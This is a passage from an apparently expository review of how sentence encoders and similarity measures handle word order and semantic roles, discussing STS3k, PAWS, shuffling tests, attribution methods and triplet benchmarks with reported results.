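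The method has other limits. The sentences are short and artificial, and some are odd ("The planet slowly pokes the wind"). The slots contain different words but never synonyms, so the regression cannot show whether "serpent" would raise the score as much as a repeated "snake" does. The verb "meets" is nearly symmetrical. If the dog meets the cat, the cat also meets the dog, so an encoder should hardly distinguish the two sentences. A linear regression also misses interactions between words, although it explains about 70 percent of the variance in most of these tests. Both trained encoders are from 2021 and have the same training data, so the results describe one generation of encoders.

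### Word overlap in natural sentences

*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studies noun compounds such as "eager beaver" and "grey matter", whose meaning may have little to do with their parts. The researchers took three natural English or Portuguese sentences for each of 460 compounds and replaced only the compound. In "John Paul II was an effective front man for the catholic church", for example, they replaced "front man" with "representative" (a synonym), "forepart woman" (a synonym for each word separately), "man" (one of the two words) or "battlefront serviceman" (random words of similar frequency).

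This design makes sentence length a proxy for lexical overlap. Exchanging two words changes a quarter of an eight-word sentence but only a twelfth of a 24-word one. The English sentences averaged 23.4 words, with an overlap above 91 percent, and the Portuguese sentences averaged 13.0 words, with an overlap above 84 percent.

Cosine similarity rose with sentence length in all nine models, in both languages and for every kind of replacement, with rank correlations from 0.26 to 0.89. For random replacements, the correlation was 0.80 in English and 0.68 in Portuguese with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, and 0.85 and 0.74 with a multilingual Sentence-BERT. Synonym replacements gave lower correlations, 0.44 and 0.26 for the OpenAI model and 0.49 and 0.46 for Sentence-BERT. He and colleagues concluded that overlap appears to dominate in every type of model, though less so in context-sensitive models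 than in averaged word vectors.

Part of this correlation is legitimate. Putting "battlefront serviceman" into a long sentence about John Paul II leaves most of what the sentence states intact, so it should stay closer to the original than a short sentence would after the same change. Length may also raise the cosine by itself, as Mitra and Kumar showed for averaged embeddings. Natural sentences follow the same pattern as templates, but these figures don't show how much of the effect is an error.

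A second comparison uses ratings from about ten people per sentence of how far the compound's meaning follows from its words, from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (fully literal). For the OpenAI model, the cosine after a synonym replacement correlated with this rating at 0.41 in natural English sentences and 0.46 in Portuguese, so scores tended to fall further for more idiomatic compounds. A good synonym should preserve the meaning of an idiom as well as that of a literal phrase, so the cosine should be unrelated to the rating.

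Replacing each word separately should have had the opposite result, with a clearly higher cosine for literal compounds, because "marriage date" is a fair substitute for "wedding day" but "restless rodent" is a poor one for "eager beaver". In natural English sentences, the correlation was only 0.21 for the OpenAI model and was not significant for the other eight models. Both results would be expected if the score followed the meanings of the individual words and largely missed the meaning of the phrase.

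### Attributing a score to pairs of tokens

Another line of work divides a similarity score among the token pairs that produced it. For an encoder that averages its token vectors, the token-pair expansion of the cosine already does this at the last layer. But each last-layer vector contains information from the whole sentence, so a large term for "snake" and "tiger" may not come from those two words alone. Getting closer to the contributions of the words themselves requires tracing the score back through the network.

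Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, did this by extending integrated gradients, a method for explaining the output of a model with one input. It compares each text with a neutral reference, in this case a row of padding tokens of the same length. For texts with inputs **a** and **b** and references **r**ₐ and **r**ᵦ, the score s is

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ (**a** − **r**ₐ)ᵢ (**J**ₐᵀ **J**ᵦ)ᵢⱼ (**b** − **r**ᵦ)ⱼ

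The matrix **J**ₐ measures how strongly each dimension of the embedding responds to each dimension of the input, averaged over steps on a straight line from the reference to the text. **J**ᵦ does the same for the other text. Summing the terms for each pair of tokens gives one number per pair, and these numbers add up to the score, apart from a small error that shrinks with more steps.

The exact version needs a reference that scores zero with every text, so Möller and colleagues shifted all embeddings, replaced the cosine with a plain dot product and retrained the encoder. Their best adjusted model had a lower rank correlation on the STS Benchmark than the ordinary version (85.9 against 87.6). *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes a later approximate version that works on any existing encoder and correlates sufficiently with the exact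 one.

In one example, the method links "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, which simple word matching would miss. Over 1,000 STS pairs, the encoder gave the most weight to nouns and verbs. The top 5 percent of token pairs accounted for 77 percent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative terms often cancel. Getting the standard deviation below 5 points took at least 78 percent of the pairs. A short list of matching words can therefore be a misleading explanation of a single score.

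The share of negative terms also depends on the layer. When the method traced the score to the network's eleventh layer, 38 percent of the terms were negative, and in one example the word "poorly" lowered the score, as it should. At the output, 95 percent of the terms were positive. Expanding the score into token pairs at the last layer can therefore hide mismatches that appear in earlier layers.

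The other method, BiLRP, passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer according to their contributions. It needs one backward pass per text for each embedding dimension. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* tests BiLRP on a task with a known answer. The paper trains BERT to output the number of nouns that two sentences share, which BERT does well (a rank correlation of 0.89 on new data), and then checks whether BiLRP highlights only those pairs of nouns. BiLRP's agreement with the true pairs was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for raw token vectors and 0.62 for a simpler gradient method. The raw vectors linked identical words of every kind, even though the trained model ignored most of them.

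Attribution shows which token pairs make up a score but, as Möller and colleagues acknowledge, not why they matter. For the snake and tiger sentences, a large contribution from pairing "snake" with "snake" would be right when the encoder compares the source with itself but misleading when it compares the source with the foil, and the method does not distinguish the two cases.

### Asking people: the STS3k sentence pairs

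The regression also lacks a comparison with human judgments. It shows that mpnet's score tracks shared participants, but people comparing "The cat vanishes" with "The cat moves" may also think first of the cat. Calling the model's weighting a bias requires evidence that people weigh the sentences differently.

In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) wrote 2,800 sentence pairs, called STS3k, and had people rate them. Each sentence is a single clause with a subject, a verb, an object and optional details such as time and place. They left out pronouns, proper names, conjunctions and explicit negation so that any difficulty would come from how the words combine.

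In 1,065 of the pairs, overlap and meaning go together much as they do in older STS sets. An example is "Malaria infects millions of people each year" with "Malaria occurs mostly in tropical countries". The other 1,735, the adversarial pairs, set overlap against meaning in both directions:

| Type of pair | Number | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added details | 679 | fewer | largely kept |
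| Paraphrase | 71 | few or none | kept |
| Two elements swapped | 538 | nearly all | changed |
| Three elements swapped | 197 | nearly all | changed |
| Four elements swapped | 179 | nearly all | changed |
| Opposite situation, without "not" | 71 | most | reversed |

In a pair with added details, "The plane crashed in the desert" becomes "The cargo plane crashed in the rocky desert near the oasis at night". In a double swap, "The professor asked the student for help" becomes "The student asked the professor for help". Quadruple swaps need small changes to stay grammatical, as when "The firm paid for the project with the new government" becomes "The new government projected increased pay for the firm".

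The raters were 501 native English speakers, excluding 22 others who failed more than one attention check. Each rated 110 pairs from 1 to 7, and each pair received about 20 ratings. Fodor and colleagues then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The instructions asked raters to consider the similarity of both the individual words and the overall idea, which if anything favours models whose scores follow shared vocabulary.

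Averaging over many raters matters because individuals disagree. In Li, Groos and Bent (2026), *Aligned Machine*, volunteers chose which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike. When exactly two people judged the same item, their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.056, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Seven current text encoders matched the human choices in 57 to 69 percent of cases, but because the raters disagreed so much, it is hard to tell how many of the mismatches are errors. Single ratings also varied in STS3k, with an average standard deviation of 0.216 on the 0-to-1 scale. But when Fodor and colleagues split the raters into halves and compared the averages, the reliability was 0.953 overall and 0.940 for the adversarial pairs alone, so the average rating is a stable target even for those pairs.

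### How the models compare with the ratings

The next table gives each model's rank correlation with human ratings. The model in the first row averages fixed word vectors. USE, SentBERT, OpenAI's embeddings and DefSent are sentence encoders, and SentBERT has the same base network as the mpnet encoder in the template study. SMATCH and WWLK compare two sentences through their AMR graphs, diagrams that a parser produces to show who does what in a sentence. S3BERT is a sentence encoder trained to reflect such graphs. Fodor and colleagues designed the last two models, which are hybrids.

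| Model | STS Benchmark | STS3k, ordinary pairs | STS3k, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.689 | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| USE | 0.795 | 0.824 | −0.071 |
| SentBERT | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.835 | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| DefSent | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| AMR with SMATCH | – | 0.666 | 0.029 |
| AMR with WWLK | – | 0.710 | −0.270 |
| S3BERT | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.122 |
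| AMR-CN (new hybrid) | – | 0.631 | 0.608 |
| VerbNet-CN (new hybrid) | – | 0.652 | 0.647 |

OpenAI's encoder scores only 0.09 higher than the averaged word vectors on the ordinary pairs and 0.146 higher on the STS Benchmark. On the adversarial pairs, nearly every encoder's score drops sharply. The averaged word vectors do worse than chance because they rank the pairs in almost the reverse of the correct order, with swapped pairs, which share nearly all their words, above pairs in which one sentence has added details.

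The correlations on the adversarial pairs depend on the mixture of pairs, which Fodor and colleagues chose so that overlap would mislead. A correlation can also be low either because swaps barely lower the encoder's cosine or because added details lower it too much. A comparison by type of pair shows that insensitivity to swaps is a large part of the problem. Relative to pairs with added details, human ratings fell from about 0.6 for a single changed element to about 0.4 for a quadruple swap, while SentBERT's and OpenAI's scores changed much less as the number of swaps increased. The template study lacked this evidence that people see a large difference in meaning where the encoders' scores differ only slightly.

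Human raters are also somewhat sensitive to form. Changing a sentence from active to passive lowered its rated similarity by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.216 for a typical added detail. The active and passive versions are logically equivalent, but the raters evidently counted the change of emphasis. A model that gave every passive a perfect score would also differ slightly from human judgment.

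#### Why the hybrids do better

VerbNet-CN never makes a single vector for a sentence. A parser first sorts the words into eight roles: verb, agent (who acts), patient and theme (what the action affects), time, manner, location and trajectory. For each role the model averages the word vectors, and it then compares the two sentences role by role:

similarity = Σᵢ βᵢ · cos(**r**ᵢ,₁, **r**ᵢ,₂)

Here **r**ᵢ,₁ and **r**ᵢ,₂ are the vectors for role i in the two sentences, and βᵢ is the weight of that role. The weight is 3 for the verb, 2 each for the agent, patient and theme, and 0.5 for each remaining role.

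Suppose the cosine is 0.3 for snake/tiger and 0.8 for both snake/serpent and bites/bitten. In the foil, the verb matches perfectly, but the agent and patient are swapped, so the model compares snake with tiger in both roles. The foil's weighted average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3)/7 = 0.60, and the paraphrase's is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 1)/7 = 0.86. The paraphrase correctly scores higher, although the model uses only fixed word vectors and a parser.

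Fodor and colleagues estimated the main weights from people's ratings of simple subject-verb-object sentences and rounded them, and the verb had the largest weight. For mpnet, a shared verb counted about half as much as a shared subject or object. The comparison is rough because one set of weights uses degrees of similarity and the other uses exact matches. Still, it suggests that mpnet's noun weighting also differs from human judgment, separately from its problem with roles.

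The hybrids are not a replacement for encoders. VerbNet-CN trails every sentence encoder in the table on ordinary STS3k pairs, and on the image captions in the STS Benchmark it scores 0.565, against 0.929 for SentBERT. Fodor and colleagues also corrected some of the parser's output by hand, and the method handles only simple clauses. Adding grammatical information does not always help. Both AMR graph comparisons failed on the adversarial pairs, and S3BERT did no better than SentBERT. The successful methods compared the meanings of words within matching roles.

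DefSent, trained to match words with their dictionary definitions, scored 0.494 on the adversarial pairs, far above the other encoders. Fodor and colleagues suspect that this training is responsible but cannot explain why it would help.

### Training on the ratings

The encoders' failure might mean that their embeddings contain no usable information about roles, or that the cosine gives this information too little weight. Fodor and colleagues tested this by training SentBERT on part of STS3k. After training on a random selection of pairs that included swaps, its correlation on the remaining pairs rose to between 0.8 and 0.85. When the training pairs were all ordinary, its correlation on the adversarial pairs rose only from 0.17 to 0.4. SentBERT could learn to handle swaps from examples of them, but training on other sentences was not enough.

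Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *From Semantics to Style*, went back to STS3k with two newer encoders, mxbai-embed-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They left each encoder unchanged and trained one linear layer on top of it, which can stretch or shrink directions in the embedding but cannot add information. With this layer, mxbai-embed-large reached a correlation of 0.813 on held-out pairs. On a sample of 100 pairs it reached 0.84, close to the 0.86 of GPT-5-mini, a language model that was given both sentences together.

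These results suggest that the vectors already contain much of the information needed to match the ratings, but that ordinary cosine similarity weights it poorly. The evidence is incomplete because the 0.813 was measured on ordinary and adversarial pairs together, and much of that figure could come from the ordinary ones. Yamauchi and Aizawa also trained separate layers on other collections of similar sentences and paraphrases, and on mxbai-embed-large the scores from any two of these layers correlated above 0.9. They concluded that some of the layers had learned a common, general criterion of similarity instead of what was particular to their own data.

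## Tests that shuffle or swap words

Collecting about 20 human ratings for every sentence pair, as Fodor and colleagues did for STS3k, is slow. A quicker test changes the order of the words in a sentence and measures how far its cosine similarity to the original falls. Shuffling the words at random requires no human writing or rating. Writing a second grammatical sentence with the same words takes more work, but people can then judge whether the meaning has changed.

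### Random shuffling

Jina AI, which develops encoders, tested random shuffling on its own model, jina-embeddings-v3. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and the scrambled "the Germany Berlin is capital of" had a cosine of 0.9295. The model's average pooling is probably not the only cause of the high score, because BGE-base, which uses the vector of the start marker instead, gave the same two texts a cosine of 0.9304.

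Jina AI then generated 180 sentences of 3 to 30 tokens and compared each with a shuffled version. The mean cosine fell from 0.929 at 3 tokens to 0.877 at 30 for BGE-base, and from 0.970 to 0.927 for an older Jina model. Jina AI's explanation is that words in a long text can move further from their neighbours, which changes their context-dependent vectors more. The evidence for this is thin because there were only about 30 sentences per length. The longer shuffled examples on Jina AI's page also contain words, such as "now", that the originals lack, so part of the drop may come from changed vocabulary.

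Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *ALIGN-SIM*, turned shuffling into a pass-or-fail criterion. For a sentence S, a paraphrase P and a jumbled version J, a good encoder should satisfy

cos(S, P) − cos(S, J) > ε

where ε is the margin that a person would expect. They made J by swapping one, two or three random pairs of words, and took S and P from Quora questions, Wikipedia and news articles. They tested 13 encoders. Five were trained sentence encoders, including Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, and eight took their embeddings from large language models such as LLaMA-2.

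With a single swap in the Quora questions, the jumbled question was usually closer to the original than the paraphrase was for the five trained encoders. The paraphrase's similarity to the original minus the jumbled question's was mostly between −0.3 and 0. All the language models except Bloom did somewhat better, and LLaMA-2's lead grew with more swaps. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word makes a model more sensitive to word order.

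This sensitivity did not make LLaMA-2 a better encoder overall. In another of their tests, a pair of Quora paraphrases had to score higher than a random pair by various margins. On average, Sentence-BERT passed in 91.1 percent of cases and LLaMA-2 in 66.7 percent.

A finer version of the test cuts a text into blocks and shuffles the blocks while keeping the order within each one, so smaller blocks destroy more of the original order. Du and Ma (2026) used it in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, a study of models that generate text from continuous vectors. For T5, a language model from Google, the cosine similarity between the shuffled and original texts fell from 0.906 with blocks of eight to 0.729 with every word shuffled. For BERT it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. The embeddings from both models therefore change more as more of the word order is lost. Two other language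 models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, changed less.

The result for GPT-2 and RoBERTa does not show that they ignore word order, because these models give almost any two texts a high cosine. In Parupudi's data, two random texts have an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2 and 0.954 in RoBERTa, compared with 0.549 in BERT and 0.316 in BGE-base. When scores are rescaled so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, BERT's 0.724 for fully shuffled text becomes 0.39, while BGE-base's 0.877 for shuffled 30-token sentences becomes 0.82. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different texts, but it fits Jina AI's suspicion that contrastive training weakens what a language model has learned about word order.

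### Why a scrambled sentence is weak evidence

These tests show that many cosines depend little on word order. They do not show that the cosines are wrong, because a scrambled sentence has no agreed meaning. For example, "Tiger the bites snake the" could be a scrambled version of "The snake bites the tiger" or "The tiger bites the snake". It describes neither event, so there is no correct value for its similarity to either sentence.

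A high score for a shuffled sentence can be reasonable. Most readers of "the Germany Berlin is capital of" would guess the intended meaning, because every true statement these words can form expresses the same fact. People also type search queries such as "Germany capital Berlin", and an encoder that placed these far from the full sentence would be less useful. Mahajan and colleagues assume that jumbling destroys the meaning, but they did not ask people to rate the jumbled sentences, and a single swap in a long sentence often leaves it easy to understand. They also note that some of their paraphrases are not true paraphrases, which makes the other half of the comparison uncertain too.

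A low score also does not prove that an encoder represents meaning well. An encoder could learn to recognize scrambled text and place it far from all other text without representing who bit whom.

### How PAWS makes pairs with a right answer

Swapping words so that the result is still a grammatical sentence avoids the problem. Jina AI's model gave "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" a cosine similarity of 0.9884. That is higher than the score for the scrambled sentence about Germany, even though the two flights go in opposite directions.

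Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) had already built 108,463 sentence pairs to test this kind of distinction in *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). In their main example, "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not "Flights from Florida to New York", which has exactly the same words as the first phrase.

Older collections contain few pairs of sentences that have the same words but different meanings. Among 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, only about 1,000 have the same words in both questions, and 80 percent of those are paraphrases. A model trained on these pairs can assume that questions with the same words have the same meaning and rarely be penalized.

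Zhang and colleagues produced their swaps in three steps:

1. Software labels each word or phrase by its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. The sequence of labels becomes a template, so the flight example has two slots for places.
2. A search refills the slots with the sentence's own words, using each once. A language model trained on a billion words scores the results for fluency.
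3. The best new sentence stays if its log-likelihood is no more than 3 below that of the original.

Only about 3 percent of candidates remained. The team also removed almost all swaps that just reordered a list, such as "A and B" to "B and A".

Swapping words usually changes the meaning. Human raters judged 67 percent of the Quora swaps and 88 percent of the Wikipedia swaps to be non-paraphrases. To get paraphrases with similar word overlap, the team translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, producing up to 25 results per sentence. They kept a result only if the cosine similarity between its word counts and the original's was at least 0.9.

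PAWS also favoured results that reorder the sentence, measured by the share of word pairs whose order flips. Between "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights to Florida from New York", 6 of the 15 word pairs flip, a rate of 0.4. But only half the results had to exceed a rate of 0.02, so many of the paraphrases are near-copies of their source, such as a sentence with "founded" in place of "formed".

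Finally, the team paired swapped sentences with back-translations of the same source. If the swap changed the meaning and the back-translation kept it, the two are not paraphrases. As a result, paraphrases and non-paraphrases share about the same proportion of words. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022), in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, measured an average overlap of 84.5 percent for paraphrases and 85.0 percent for non-paraphrases in the Wikipedia part. In an older Microsoft collection of news sentences, the figures were 56.0 and 42.6 percent, so overlap alone helped tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases there.

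Raters first saw each swapped sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it, and 88 percent passed. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Individual judgments matched the majority 92.0 percent of the time for Quora and 94.7 percent for Wikipedia, and the team used only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One excluded pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Two of the five raters considered the questions equivalent, which is defensible because difference is symmetrical.

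The collection has 12,665 pairs from Quora and 65,401 from Wikipedia. Another 30,397 Wikipedia pairs come from swapping alone and serve only as extra training data.

### How the first models did

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on ordinary Quora pairs. All six were more than 83 percent accurate on other ordinary Quora pairs but less than 40 percent accurate on the PAWS pairs from Quora. They came close to calling every PAWS pair a paraphrase, which would give an accuracy of about 30 percent because about 70 percent of those pairs are non-paraphrases.

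The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns of figures are for PAWS pairs from Quora, and the last is for PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, after training on the Wikipedia part of PAWS.

| Model | What it compares | Ordinary training | PAWS pairs added | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | two embeddings, by cosine | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | two embeddings, by cosine | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
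| ESIM | two encodings, by a trained classifier | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| DecAtt | matched words | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | all word pairs | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | both sentences, read together | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

Training on about 12,000 extra pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 33.5 to 85.0 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5 percent. Evidently BERT could learn the distinction but had seen too few examples that required it.

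Some models still failed after training on more examples. BOW, which represents a sentence by its single words and adjacent word pairs, scored 55.8 percent on Wikipedia, the same as a model that never calls anything a paraphrase. DecAtt compares two sentences by matching their words' fixed vectors and adding up the results. Every word in "flights from New York to Florida" has an exact match in "flights from Florida to New York", so the total is the same as if DecAtt had compared the sentence with itself, and training cannot change that.

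Zhang and colleagues confirmed this explanation by giving DecAtt word vectors from a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, so that each vector depends on the surrounding words. Accuracy on Wikipedia rose from 57.1 to 68.6 percent, and to 88.8 percent when the model also trained first on a larger set of pairs without human labels.

The widely quoted rise in accuracy from under 40 to 85 percent is for BERT used as a pairwise model, which reads both sentences together. Of the six models tested, only BOW and the BiLSTM were sentence encoders scored by cosine, and the BiLSTM reached 57.6 percent on the Quora pairs, below the roughly 70 percent that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score. The 2019 results showed that a network can learn to tell the flight sentences apart when it reads them together, but gave much less evidence about whether a single vector per sentence is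 enough.

### What sentence encoders score on PAWS

*The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) reports that Sentence-BERT's average cosine for PAWS pairs from Wikipedia was 0.97 for paraphrases and 0.96 for non-paraphrases. For ordinary Quora pairs, the averages were 0.87 and 0.56. Tacheny points out that software that removes duplicates often accepts any pair above a fixed cosine. With PAWS sentences, such a rule would accept or reject nearly every pair.

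Tuning the threshold helps little. Peng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each of three encoders on separate pairs, then applied it to the Wikipedia test set. Plain BERT with average pooling scored 56.8 percent, Sentence-BERT 60.6 and SimCSE 62.6, while always answering "no" scores 55.8. On the Quora part, the three encoders scored between 73.0 and 75.5 percent, while always answering "no" scores about 70.

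The choice of measure can hide how bad this is. Peng and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are paraphrases) and recall (the share of paraphrases that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The three encoders have an F1 of 61.3 to 61.8 on Wikipedia, about the same as a program that labels every pair a paraphrase. Such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.442, the share of paraphrases in the data, which gives an F1 of 61.3. BERT and SimCSE accepted nearly every pair and recognised only 0.09 and 0.27 percent of the non-paraphrases. Sentence-BERT recognised 9.14 percent.

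Peng and colleagues improved the results of the same encoders without retraining them. They split each sentence into short spans, each with a verb and one of its participants or details, and averaged the token vectors in each span. Then they matched spans between the two sentences and averaged the cosines of the matches. SimCSE's accuracy on Wikipedia rose from 62.6 to 66.0 percent, and it now correctly classified 52 percent of the non-paraphrases. Like the role-by-role comparison of Fodor and colleagues, this method compares parts of sentences before combining them, so who did what has more influence on the score.

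The newest figures, from Deng's *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), use AUC, which doesn't require a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Deng used 900 English pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual extension of PAWS, and matched the word overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases even more closely.

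Most of the 19 encoders had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65. The highest score was 0.701, from BGE-large-zh, a model made for Chinese. The best encoder trained for English was mpnet-base at 0.653, and E5-Mistral-7B, with seven billion parameters, reached 0.613. So current encoders separate the pairs slightly better than chance, and word order has only a small effect on their scores.

Replacing cosine does not change this. Parupudi tried 18 alternatives on PAWS. For the ten encoders that spread their variance evenly, the rank correlation between cosine and the PAWS labels averaged 0.236, compared with 0.593 for ordinary Quora pairs, and the best alternative did not improve it. For the other nine, the correlation averaged 0.142, and the best alternative raised it by 0.030. Since 44 percent of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a correlation of 0.236 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, close to Deng's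 results.

Deng also trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings, which raised one small encoder's AUC only from 0.588 to 0.607. This seems to conflict with Yamauchi and Aizawa, whose linear layer brought an encoder close to human ratings on STS3k. But STS3k includes many easier, ordinary pairs, and its sentences are single clauses. PAWS sentences from Wikipedia are often longer, and a swap may affect only one detail. The two results don't establish how much information about roles a linear method can recover from an embedding.

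An AUC can be misleading because it compares pairs built from different source sentences. A long sentence with one swap may have a higher cosine with its source than a good paraphrase of a short sentence has with its own, even if the encoder ranks the versions of each sentence correctly. When Li and colleagues compared PAWS paraphrases with edited copies of the same source, many encoders scored the paraphrase as closer to the source over 90 percent of the time.

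### Reading both sentences together

Deng gave the same 900 pairs to six pairwise models, of the kind that search systems use to re-order results.

| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-reranker-large | pairwise | 0.940 |
| BGE-reranker-v2-m3 | pairwise | 0.902 |
| BGE-reranker-base | pairwise | 0.888 |
| Jina reranker-v2 | pairwise | 0.639 |
| Two MiniLM rerankers | pairwise | 0.545–0.558 |
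| Best of 19 encoders | sentence encoder | 0.701 |

The BGE models do far better than any encoder, but the other three do no better than typical encoders. Deng's explanation is that these three score whether a passage is relevant to a query, and the return flight is arguably relevant. A pairwise model can use word order, but whether it does depends on its training.

Ordinary language models also do better when they read both sentences together. Deng gave several of them both sentences in one text and trained a linear classifier on the internal vector of the last token. For models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families with at least 1.5 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96. It fell to chance when an unrelated sentence replaced the second one. The AUC was also near chance when the same models read each sentence in a separate run and a classifier received both vectors.

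The separate runs preserve some of the information. Deng trained a small network to compare all the token vectors from the two runs. With 49,000 PAWS pairs, it reached 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the language model. Retraining the encoders themselves on PAWS raises their AUC to between 0.87 and 0.93 but worsens their performance on other tasks.

Deng tested the practical effect of this weakness by simulating a question-answering service with 2,222 PAWS sentences as its entries. For 375 queries, the collection held both the correct entry and a word-swapped twin with a different meaning. Cosine similarity ranked the correct entry first for only 46.8 percent of these queries. For another 300 queries, the collection held the twin but not the correct entry. The system should have declined to answer these, but it returned the twin 99 percent of the time.

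Deng then had a seven-billion-parameter language model read each query with its ten best matches, and combined the model's score with the cosine similarity. The correct entry came first for 89.6 percent of the queries with a twin, but the system still answered 55 percent of the queries it should have declined.

Deng deliberately filled this collection with twins. In a second simulation, with real Quora questions, cosine similarity alone put the right entry first 86.2 percent of the time and wrongly returned an answer for only 12.5 percent of the queries that had no correct entry. Natural twins seem to be rare on Quora, where Zhang and colleagues counted about 200 non-paraphrases that share all their words among 400,000 pairs. Flight searches, sports results and legal records probably contain many more, because the same names often recur in different roles.

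## Tests that set a paraphrase against a near-copy

PAWS asks for a yes or no about each pair of sentences, so grading an encoder on it means comparing cosines that come from different source sentences. Another kind of test keeps the source fixed. It supplies a source text, a paraphrase and a foil, and counts how often the encoder scores the paraphrase closer to the source. This share is the triplet accuracy:

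TACC = (1/|T|) Σ I[cos(**s**, **p**) > cos(**s**, **f**)]

T is the set of triplets, and **s**, **p** and **f** are the embeddings of a source, its paraphrase and its foil. I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give an accuracy of 0.5. With averaged word vectors, the snake and tiger triplet contributes 0, because no paraphrase can exceed the foil's cosine of 1.

The ranking only requires people to agree that the paraphrase should score higher than the foil, not how high the foil's score should be. It also doesn't depend on how high an encoder's cosines generally run. The source's topic and length affect both cosines, so their effects largely cancel out.

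Triplet accuracy has two weaknesses. First, a paraphrase that outscores the foil by 0.001 counts as much as one that outscores it by 0.3, so an encoder can have high triplet accuracy and still offer no usable threshold. Second, the test is valid only if the paraphrase is closer in meaning than the foil. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) lists as an error a result for the query "clean plate". The encoder scored "clean dish" at 0.832 and the intended paraphrase, "free of dirt plate", at 0.487, so the intended paraphrase ranked 83rd. Many readers would call "clean dish" the better paraphrase.

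### Making foils from a meaning graph

Sentence Smith, which Li and colleagues presented in November 2025, makes foils by rule, so that testers know what kind of change each one contains. It works in four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into an AMR graph. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has a node for the biting, one link to the snake as the biter and another to the tiger as the bitten.
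2. A rule edits the graph, for example by exchanging the snake and the tiger.
3. A second network writes a sentence from the edited graph.
4. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, compares the new sentence with the original.

There are five kinds of edit. Li and colleagues show all of them on the sentence "I'm happy that things are going so well":

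| Edit | Change to the graph | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | adds a negation to a random node | I'm happy things aren't going so well for me |
| Role swap | exchanges two random nodes | So happy things are going so well for me |
| Underspecification | deletes an outer node | Happy things are going so well |
| Antonym | puts in a word's opposite | I'm happy things are stopping so well |
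| Hypernym | puts in a broader term | I'm happy the attributes are going so well |

Not all of these sentences make good foils. The underspecified sentence is nearly a paraphrase, since the entailment model gave a 96.2 percent probability that it follows from the original. Li and colleagues therefore kept a foil only if the model gave a probability above 90 percent that it contradicted the original. Of the five sentences in the table, only the negation and the antonym meet this threshold.

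The paraphrases come from two existing collections, PAWS and a set written by ChatGPT. The team used only the true paraphrases from PAWS. After filtering, 1,737 triplets remained from PAWS and 11,456 from the ChatGPT set.

Two annotators checked 100 foils from each set and judged that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 percent of them. They rated 34 to 45 percent of the foils as less fluent than their source and 18 to 36 percent as more fluent, depending on the annotator and the set. They compared each foil only with its source, and did not check that the paraphrases kept the meaning or that each foil contained the intended edit and no other.

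### How English encoders rank the two

Li and colleagues tested 29 encoders, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives triplet accuracy in percent for seven of them and the average across all 29.

| Encoder | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 95.5 | 69.6 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 |
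| SGPT-125M | 76.6 | 38.9 |
| komninos | 91.4 | 32.6 |
| Average of 29 | 91.9 | 58.3 |

The last encoder, komninos, averages fixed word vectors, which ignores word order. It still ranked 91.4 percent of the PAWS triplets correctly, so these triplets hardly test for structural bias. PAWS paraphrases share most of their words with their sources, while the foils pass through a parser and a generator that often reword them. The paraphrase is therefore often closer to the source than the foil is, and a score based on shared words would pick it.

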